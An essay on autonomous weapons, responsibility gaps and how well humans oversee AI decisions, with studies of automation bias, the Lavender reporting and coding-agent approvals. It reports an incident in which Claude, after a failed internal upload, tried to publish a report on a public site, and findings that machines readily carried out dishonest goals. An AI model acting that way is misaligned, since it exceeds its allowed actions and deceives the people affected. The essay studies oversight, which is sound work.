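Companies that supply AI models became part of the argument in February 2026. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted contracts that permitted "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive wrote that the department had threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a supply chain risk, and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act.

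He argued that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and that, without proper oversight, they could not be trusted to show the critical judgement of professional troops. But he also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help make the systems more reliable. His objection is to today's machines, and a good enough test result would remove it. It also does not cover many other military uses of AI. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces picked out close to 1,000 targets with help from an Anthropic chatbot, according to a Washington Post report that IANS cites.

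OpenAI did reach an agreement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces one of the company's published red lines, that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* is weaker, forbidding the system to direct such weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, and its directive refers to judgement, not control, so this clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI gets better protection in practice from supplying the model only through the cloud and not installing it on devices in the field, where a weapon might need it.

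### Nobody to blame

Other objections would remain even if the machines worked well. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises one in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot did this, we would try him for a war crime.

Sparrow asks who could be held responsible in the pilot's place. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could make mistakes, and a system that learns will do things they could not foresee. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the mission but not this attack, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices. We can't sensibly punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes that a war can be fought justly only if someone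 can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control everything they do but are too young to bear the blame themselves. Tzvi Pesach Frank saw a similar problem when a child kneads matzah, which must be made for the sake of the commandment. Because the child has a mind of their own, an adult's intention cannot govern the kneading, but the child is too young to supply the required intention.

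One answer is that the commander knew the weapon might go wrong and launched it anyway, which is usually enough for blame. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would give the victims' families someone to name, much as Australian statutes attribute a computer's decisions to a department head. But Sparrow asks who can *fairly* be blamed, and it seems harsh to treat a general as a war criminal for an attack she could not have predicted, just because she had agreed to take responsibility.

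A better answer is that Sparrow asks for too much. A shell with an undetectable defect may kill a family without anyone being to blame, yet few people conclude that artillery is always unjust. Sparrow would say that the shell merely malfunctioned, whereas the aircraft selected its victims. So his argument depends on whether a machine's selection of a target is more like a choice or a defect. If it is more like a defect, the familiar questions of how often it happens and whether anyone was careless apply.

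### The wrong reasons, or none

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) set reliability aside. They suppose that a machine makes exactly the choices a morally excellent soldier would make, and they still find something wrong with it.

Their argument starts with a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. His country then fights a just war against an army drawn from that group. He enlists, obeys every rule and kills only people he is permitted to kill. Most of us would rather send someone else. A machine doesn't hate anyone, so they also describe a sociopath who follows orders but does not see harm to other people as a reason not to do something. A machine is at best like the sociopath, because it cannot act for a reason at all. In the terms used for matzah, it lacks an intention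 for a purpose.

The paper treats this as one consideration among others, which a machine that saved enough lives could outweigh. But the examples may not show what they are meant to show. We may distrust the hateful soldier because we expect him to break the rules once nobody is watching, and it is hard to keep in mind that the example stipulates he never will. The law of war also doesn't require good motives. If he shoots a lawful target out of hatred, he has committed no war crime, just as meat can be kosher even if the animal was killed by a knife thrown at a wall.

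One could also say that the reasons belong to the people who send the machine, just as the reasons for firing a bullet belong to the shooter. Frank defended the matzah machine similarly. This argument works fairly well if the commander knows what the machine will hit. If she knows only the type of target, she has reasons for destroying things of that type, but nobody has a reason for killing these particular people today.

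### Death by machine and human dignity

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked governments to halt work on what he called lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. He wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He thought a human being should consider whether a particular person has to die before that person is killed. In later work he stressed that a machine reduces its victim to data and leaves no room for an appeal to mercy.

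As with the right-reasons argument, no improvement in accuracy would answer this objection. But much ordinary killing in war already fails the test. A pilot who bombs a barracks from 10,000 metres does not consider each person asleep in it, and a sailor whose ship strikes a mine has nobody to appeal to. It is also hard to believe that someone hacked to death by a neighbour who looks him in the eye has died with more dignity than someone killed by a missile.

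Heyns could reply that bombs and mines are also bad, and most countries have banned landmines aimed at people. The argument seems most convincing when a soldier could show the victim mercy, for example at a checkpoint or in a house search, where the soldier might notice that a man is confused or trying to surrender. It has very little force against a naval gun that shoots down missiles.

### Are humans the problem?

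Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, rejected all of these arguments in a 2023 article. Schwarz and Renic describe his case at length to answer it in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). He accuses critics of treating humans as good in themselves, as if only humans could have morality, suffer, take risks or kill with dignity. In his view, a machine does not decide anything in the human sense, because a person has already determined which kinds of people and objects it will attack.

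He also does not think the gap between the person and the target is new. The CAPTOR, a Cold War naval mine, releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Soldiers who practise "reconnaissance by fire" shoot at places where an enemy may be hiding, without knowing whom they will hit.

Heller's positive argument is that humans are bad at obeying the laws of war. He lists biases such as overconfidence, stereotyping and the habit of noticing only what confirms a suspicion, and he finds that training does little to correct them. He thinks some central tasks, including recognising a surrender, are mostly object recognition. He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution". If autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, anyone who rejects them on principle has to accept the additional deaths.

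The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued along similar lines for years. He cited a 2006 survey by US Army medical staff, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property when they did not have to. Arkin's most persuasive point is that robots do not act out of fear. A soldier who thinks an approaching car may contain a bomb has a second or two to save his own life, whereas a robot can hold its fire and risk being destroyed. Heyns's report concedes that robots would not kill from panic or revenge, and would not rape.

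Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who fires into a hedge still understands what it is to kill someone, even if he doesn't know who is behind it. They also want Heller to compare real soldiers with real machines, which learn from incomplete or unsuitable data and may fail in conditions they weren't tested in. The second reply is weaker now, because AI has improved a great deal since they wrote in May 2025. But doing well on general tests doesn't show how a targeting system will perform against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

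Unlike machines, soldiers can refuse an order, and measures of accuracy do not capture this difference. A machine that follows its instructions perfectly also follows bad ones because, like the Talmud's courtyard, it cannot refuse. An army that relies on such weapons removes soldiers who might shoot from fear, but it also loses those who would refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Tracking and tracing

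In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers then at Delft, tried to say what control would have to consist of.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with a theory by the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when a person controls his own actions. On this theory, a person is in control when the process that leads him to act is his own and responds to reasons, so that he would act differently if he had good reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

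*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. A system that does the right thing meets this condition only if it was also disposed to act differently had the reasons supported a different action.

*Tracing* requires that a system's actions can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. This person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others can legitimately blame her for those effects.

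Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. A person who watches but cannot understand what he sees contributes nothing to tracking and may also fail the tracing condition. A hunter who releases a well-trained dog meets the conditions better, even though he does not choose which deer it catches.

The account also requires only that the machine respond to reasons, not that it have them, so it would not satisfy Purves and his colleagues. It answers Sparrow more directly, because if a system passes the tracing test, somebody can fairly be blamed for what it does.

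### One hour over farmland

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an artillery officer sends one to search a six-kilometre-wide circle of farmland from 2 to 3 p.m. It recognises one type of rocket launcher and attacks the first one it finds, and she cannot call it back. Pictures taken at 1.50 p.m. show a launcher, its crew and no civilians nearby.

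The officer wants to destroy the launcher because it threatens her troops. She does not want to kill people who have surrendered, to kill many civilians for the sake of one launcher, or to break a ceasefire. The munition can respond only to the launcher's shape.

| What the munition finds at 2.40 | Does the officer have reason to attack? | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher and its crew in an empty field | Yes | Yes |
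| The launcher, with 30 refugees resting beside it | No | Yes |
| The launcher, with its crew beside it waving a white flag | No | Yes |
| The launcher and its crew, ten minutes after a ceasefire | No | Yes |

Suppose the officer is lucky and the field is empty, so the munition destroys the launcher and harms nobody else. It still fails the tracking test, because it would have struck the launcher in the other three cases too.

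Better sensors would help with the refugees and perhaps the white flag, but the ceasefire would require a radio link. She could also improve the tracking without changing the munition. In an hour, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could reach the launcher from 60 kilometres away, so she would need to know about every road within that distance. If she sent the munition for only five minutes, the distance would fall to five kilometres. Over a closed military zone, even a crude sensor might be acceptable for that long, because so little could change before the attack. The whole arrangement, including her decision about where and for how long to use the munition, would then track her reasons.

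Tracing depends on what she knew. If her instructors told her only that the munition attacks launchers, she may not have realised that it does not take people into account. Its engineers know this, but they don't know about the farmland where she used it. Each understands part of what happened, and possibly nobody meets the condition. If somebody had taught her properly, the attack would trace back to her. Tracing it to her would not save the refugees, though the training might have led her to reconsider the launch.

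She meant to destroy the launcher in the pictures. If another of the same type drives in at 2.45, her instructions cover it, but she never had it in mind. Ibn Uthaymeen would presumably have drawn a similar distinction, since he let one invocation cover only the birds already hanging on the line.

The account leaves open how closely a system has to track people's reasons, which frightened soldiers don't track perfectly either. It also needs the word "moral", because if the officer had wanted to kill the refugees, a more sophisticated munition could have tracked her wishes very well.

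### Blood shed by man

In Genesis 9:6, God tells Noah that whoever sheds the blood of man, "by man shall his blood be shed". If the verse is a rule about who may do the killing, it excludes machines. The verse is about punishing murderers, but one could extend it to war by arguing that if even a murderer must be killed by a human, a machine should not kill a soldier who has murdered nobody.

The Hebrew is less clear than the translation, because the word for "by man" can also mean "within man" and belong to the first half of the sentence. Tzvi Ashkenazi relied on this reading when he argued that destroying a golem was not murder, and the Talmud reports a view that uses it to prohibit killing a fetus. This ambiguity makes the verse a weak basis for a ban on autonomous weapons.

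Maimonides drew on the passage in his laws of murder, under which a court may execute a killer only if he did the killing himself. A man who hires a murderer, or ties up his victim in front of a lion, is guilty of bloodshed and answers to God for it, but only a king may put him to death. If an autonomous weapon is like the lion, a person who sends it unlawfully bears the full guilt but escapes the ordinary penalty, whereas if it is like an arrow, the court could execute him as a murderer. Nevins wanted to avoid this situation altogether, and his responsum reserves decisions over life and death for humans.

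Hanafi law treats indirect killing in a similar way. If someone digs a well in a public road and a passer-by falls in and dies, the digger's kin group owes compensation, but the digger does not face retaliation as a killer. The digger counts only as an indirect cause of the death, even though a person who sets a blade for a deer may count as its slaughterer. The responsibility gap that Sparrow describes is therefore older than robots, and jurists addressed part of it by requiring compensation.

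Muslim scholars seem to have written much less about autonomous weapons than about mechanical animal slaughter, but they have old rules for indiscriminate weapons. Ahmed Al-Dawoody, who advises the ICRC on Islamic law, has discussed classical debates about catapults and poisoned arrows. The *Hidaya*, the Hanafi manual, lets attackers shoot at an enemy who shelters behind Muslim children or captives, but tells them to intend only the enemy, because they can still distinguish the two groups in intention when they cannot do so in action.

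The *Hidaya*'s reason for this is that people must obey as far as they are able. The artillery officer could cite it as a precedent, since she can also say that she intended to hit only the launcher, but if a better sensor would let her spare the refugees, she is able to do more than intend well. The same reasoning could favour a machine over a soldier if the machine were better at telling refugees from targets.

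In June 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

In *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham says he thinks much of this alarm about autonomous weapons is a phobia. He finds that most of the usual fears apply just as much to people. Soldiers also misidentify targets, countries already fight according to different values, and nuclear weapons do far more damage. Ordinary missiles make calculations in flight, so it is hard to say where autonomy begins. He also doubts that a ban would work, because democracies would obey it and terrorists and dictators would not.

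He suspects that people who argue about consequences are really frightened that something non-human would decide their fate. He may well be right about some of them. It does help to separate Amodei's objection, which better engineering could answer, from Heyns's, which it could not. But an objection isn't a phobia just because it isn't about consequences, as the case of the woman whose brother let ChatGPT apologise for him shows.

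Abraham also disputes an argument by two law professors, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti. They argue that a state at war is exercising governmental power and so owes the people it may kill a real use of discretion in each case, whereas a programmed machine would settle the decision in advance. Abraham answers that they are picturing rigid software, and that a system that learns from examples can respond to circumstances nobody listed. This addresses the worry about fixed rules, but not their other claim, that the discretion is for the state's officials to exercise.

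At the end of the column, Abraham describes a proposal by his son Yossi. Israel would publish a list of houses or other facilities in Gaza, and each rocket fired from Gaza would automatically trigger the bombing of the next one on the list, after a warning to let people leave. Abraham is inclined to support the idea, at least as something to discuss, and he insists that those who build and operate such a system remain responsible for what it does. The system would easily pass the tracing test, since its designers would have announced everything beforehand. But a rocket launch would trigger the bombing regardless of who had fired the rocket or whether anyone was still in the house.

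## Whether a human who approves a machine's decision has made it

Yossi Abraham's list of houses would probably alarm fewer people if an officer had to approve each bombing. Many rules on automation require this kind of approval, so that when a machine proposes something, nothing happens until an authorized person presses a button. He presses it on purpose, so he intends to act, but whether he has decided anything about the particular house depends on what he considered first.

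An officer who checks whether anyone is still inside the house, and would refuse if someone were, has made a decision about it even if he agrees with the machine every time. If he approves whatever comes up, his only decision was to trust the machine. Both kinds of officer approve everything while the machine's proposals are good, so nobody can tell them apart. Researchers therefore give reviewers some wrong proposals and count how many they reject.

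### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly checking it, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls it an error of commission when people follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

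The review's clearest example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the product. Twelve of the other forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

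These numbers exaggerate the harm somewhat, because the comparison is with radiologists who had a correct suggestion, not with radiologists working alone. A product that was wrong three times in ten would also be a poor one. But it is hard to say that an inexperienced radiologist in this experiment made her own decision about a mammogram when her rating depended so heavily on the suggestion she was shown.

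In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so most patients would be better off if their doctors had this tool.

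In 48 of the decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician who was already wavering may have read them generously. Still, citations are supposed to help physicians check the AI's answer, and here they seem to have often led physicians to give up correct answers of their own.

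The rate at which experts drop a correct judgement for wrong AI advice looks much more reassuring when it is calculated over all decisions, including those in which the AI was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) calculates it this way and reports that pathology experts did so in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. By the same method, the rate for the physicians in Chanda's study was only 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%, although they did so in 35% of the cases where it was possible. The 2% measures how often the tool does harm, but a hospital that wants to know whether its physicians are a check on the tool should look at the 35%.

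Reviewers can also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked each mammogram after either an AI or a human had read it. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the final decision would be right were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake as if a human had. But the AI also raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%).

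These second readers had the same mammogram in front of them and the training to read it. Physicians who check AI-drafted messages to patients are in a weaker position because they have to remember or look up what the message should have said. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

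Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation is one of the better-supported remedies, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase reliance on the machine, but they help when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone. Deciding first also has a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure, because a physician who has written down her own answer has made a decision about the patient. If she then changes it, she has her original answer to compare with the machine's.

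### What has changed since Green's critique

Governments adopted human review long before most of this evidence existed. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they all rested on the untested assumption that people can provide this oversight, though the evidence suggested that they could not. Green argued that the policies therefore made things worse, because they gave agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and let vendors and officials avoid responsibility for the harm.

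Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

Later research supports his demand for evidence more clearly than his pessimism about people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies in which judges and other officials frequently overrode the algorithm. Some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used information it didn't have. But in one study of sentencing, a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted whether the judge would depart from the algorithm's advice. A judge who overrides the advice has clearly made his own decision, but it may be worse than the one the algorithm recommended.

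Research for the European Commission found the same difficulty in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between candidates with the help of AI recommendations. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. They rejected nearly half of the advice, but their rejections had little to do with whether it was discriminatory. According to the Commission's summary, human oversight did not prevent discrimination, and the professionals' own biases affected their choices even when the AI was fair.

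Human monitors may even step in at the wrong moments. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

Public agencies still point to human reviewers to reassure people. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a program that supports caseworkers. According to the entry, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this "comforting but shaky", because the caseworker and her managers may think the program is more objective than she is. She might then almost never overrule it, even though she is allowed to. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score counts as the decision itself if a lender follows it that closely, no matter who signs the refusal.

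### Twenty seconds for each target

In *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described how Israel's army had chosen people to bomb in Gaza. The article, published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call, relied on six anonymous intelligence officers, who said that an AI system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to +972 Magazine, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes in the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

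An officer still had to authorise each bombing. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he would spend about "20 seconds" on a target, just to make sure it was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Another, whom the article calls B., said officers had at first checked for mistakes by the machine, but later relied on it and verified only that the target was a man (Common Dreams carries part of his account). The sources also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

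The army denied much of this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants and that the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2024) summary, the army held that the computer's data was advisory and that humans made the key decisions.

The 20-second figure comes from one person's account of his own work, and nobody outside the army can check how typical it was. If it was typical, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A short review can still be meaningful, since an expert can recognise some things at a glance. What the officers looked for matters more than how long they took. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 people on the list would not have belonged there by the army's own standard, and checking that a target is male would catch only the women among them.

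So the army's statement that humans made the decisions and the sources' statement that those humans were a rubber stamp can both be partly true. On the sources' account, an officer decided to go ahead with this bombing and meant to kill the man on the screen, but nobody decided that the man was a militant, which was the reason for killing him. The officer's approval also let the army trace the attack to a person, although he may have understood very little of how the machine picked its target.

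### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act is meant to make human review more than a formality. It covers "high-risk" civilian systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a place at a school or a loan. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt, so the Act would not apply to anything like Lavender.

Article 14 requires the maker of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training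 and authority.

A person can have the power to overrule a machine without having considered the case. A bank could satisfy most of Article 14 with a well-trained employee who watches thousands of loan decisions and steps in when something looks odd. If she doesn't step in, she has not decided that any particular applicant should be refused. The article is stricter about systems that recognise people from a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for police, border and asylum work where this is disproportionate under the law. Two people who must each confirm that the face belongs to the suspect are much closer to making the decision themselves than the bank employee is.

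Awareness of automation bias may also do little to prevent it. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions contained serious planted errors for one group and none for the other. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't fully protect them from the errors.

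These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the law firm VdA, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, as a safety component or otherwise. The 2027 date covers the systems used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

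### Giving the machine only a goal

A person can also start the process by telling the machine what he wants and leave the rest to it. He then has no proposal to approve, and may never learn what the machine did.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, of how delegating to a machine affects honesty. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules, such as what to report if the die showed a two, about 75% were honest. When they only set the machine a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

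*Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports in its preprint abstract that the effects held whether delegation was voluntary or mandatory, which suggests that they did not arise simply because dishonest people chose to delegate. Cheating also increased when people could steer the machine by choosing its training examples, which likewise spared them from telling it what to do.

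To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write a lie in advance, such as "if the die shows two, report six", which then applies to every roll of two. A participant who turns a dial towards profit also intends to earn more, but he writes nothing false and can avoid thinking about how the money will be earned. Some people also avoided spelling out the lie when they instructed the machine in words. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the machine to do what it thought was right, and added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

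This participant's lie in the die task is difficult to excuse. The roll was fixed, so the machine could earn him more only by misreporting it, as anyone who thought about it for a moment would have seen. His vagueness hid the lie from him, but he was still responsible for it. Outside the laboratory, people often have a better claim that they didn't intend the deception. A manager who tells an AI agent to increase sales leaves it plenty of honest ways to do so. If it deceives customers, she may not have meant it to, and she may also have preferred not to ask. Her instruction fits both states of mind equally well, which makes it attractive to someone who wants the result without having chosen the means.

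A human subordinate might have asked her what she meant, or refused. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that machines were often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Newer models may refuse such instructions more often than those of 2025, but this is unlikely to help when nobody has told the model to be dishonest.

### Supervising an agent

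AI agents combine both arrangements. A developer gives a coding agent a goal, and the agent takes dozens or hundreds of steps, such as reading files, running commands and changing code. Until recently, most of these agents asked permission before any step that might do damage.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most were presumably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

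Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing the requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. But the decline within a session is harder to explain by those conditions, because they stayed the same throughout. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also describe clicking through familiar prompts when they are tired or in a hurry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. A developer faces far fewer requests than a man naming God over 140 chickens a minute, yet the developer's attention seems to fade too.

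In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can miss the harm these actions do, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without looking closely more often than the others did.

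People also seem unable to tell when they have stopped paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and participants had been told that the checks covered only the basics. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't notice it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect as on those where they didn't.

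A visible failure made participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came directly after an obvious failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. Expertise helped more reliably. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people.

Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

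People who can't judge every step might instead form a batch intention, deciding in advance how to treat whole kinds of action. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 non-programmers supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

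The group that set standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the group that judged each one. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan's comparison can't show why this group approved more than the other did. Perhaps someone who has told the system to ask feels that being asked is protection enough.

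Experienced users of Claude Code supervise it differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it some 750 times did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They had stopped deciding on each step and were watching for the steps that mattered. This may be a better use of their attention, although the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

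Users also have a chance to decide before the agent starts. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. People who turn down two plans in five are plainly reading them, though rejecting a plan doesn't prove good judgement. A developer who reads a plan, has one step changed and approves the rest has decided what the agent should do, even if she never looks at the commands that carry it out.

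Her decision covers those commands only while the agent keeps to the plan. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped it and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

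## How far these rules carry over to decisions made by AI

Suppose a government agency uses AI to check whether people who receive disability payments are still too ill to work, and ends payments in 10,000 cases a month. The agency could set its policy once and let the program run. It could have an official click to approve every case. Or it could let the program end the payments and have officials judge only the cases that people contest. Under any of these designs, the agency could claim that humans are in charge.

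Religious law seems a good test of that claim, because rabbis and Muslim jurists have spent centuries working out when an act done through a device, an animal or another person is still one's own. Some of their answers fit the agency well. Nevins describes a rule that a courier who isn't Jewish cannot serve as a husband's agent in delivering a Jewish bill of divorce, but can carry the document if the husband has appointed a Jewish agent to receive it and deliver it to the wife. The rabbis called the courier's part "the act of a monkey". A program that carries a decision from one responsible official to another is in the same position as the courier.

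Nahmanides drew another distinction in explaining the Sabbath laws. When a man ploughs with a yoked animal, the work is his, because the animal is like a tool in a craftsman's hand. But a donkey that he urges along with a load walks of its own accord, even if it responds to him somewhat. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, suggest that a driverless car is more like the donkey. A program that stops payments above a fixed income is more like the yoked animal, while one that has learned from old files to recognise recovery is closer to the donkey.

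### Rules that rest on revelation

The rabbis require human force in slaughter because of a verse in Deuteronomy. Someone who doesn't accept Deuteronomy's authority has no reason to care about the requirement. There is also no verse about who may end a disability payment.

People who reject the authority behind these distinctions can still find them useful. Without relying on scripture, American legislators let a manager's settings cover later orders, and Australian judges looked for a mental process behind a tax letter. But the distinctions only help the agency identify the kinds of human involvement. To decide which kind to require, the agency needs its own reason, such as making fewer mistakes or treating claimants fairly.

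Religious scholars are also cautious about this step. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which requires a slaughterer to name God when killing chickens, considered AI in May 2025. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits people to develop and use AI under six conditions, including a lawful purpose, the protection of rights and honesty about its use. None of these conditions requires a human to make or approve a decision. The Academy also recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality.

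AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* that before applying an old rule to AI, a jurist must verify that AI has the feature on which the rule depends. He would ask, for example, whether a system is a mere tool or learns and produces results that its programmer could not foresee. For most questions they recommend weighing benefits against harms, but only where Islamic law has not clearly prohibited the act. They also argue that secular law determines who is liable but often does not address moral duty. This criticism seems fair for their main example, an American statute that shields online platforms from claims over what users post, but less fair for public agencies, which often have legal duties to hear people and give reasons.

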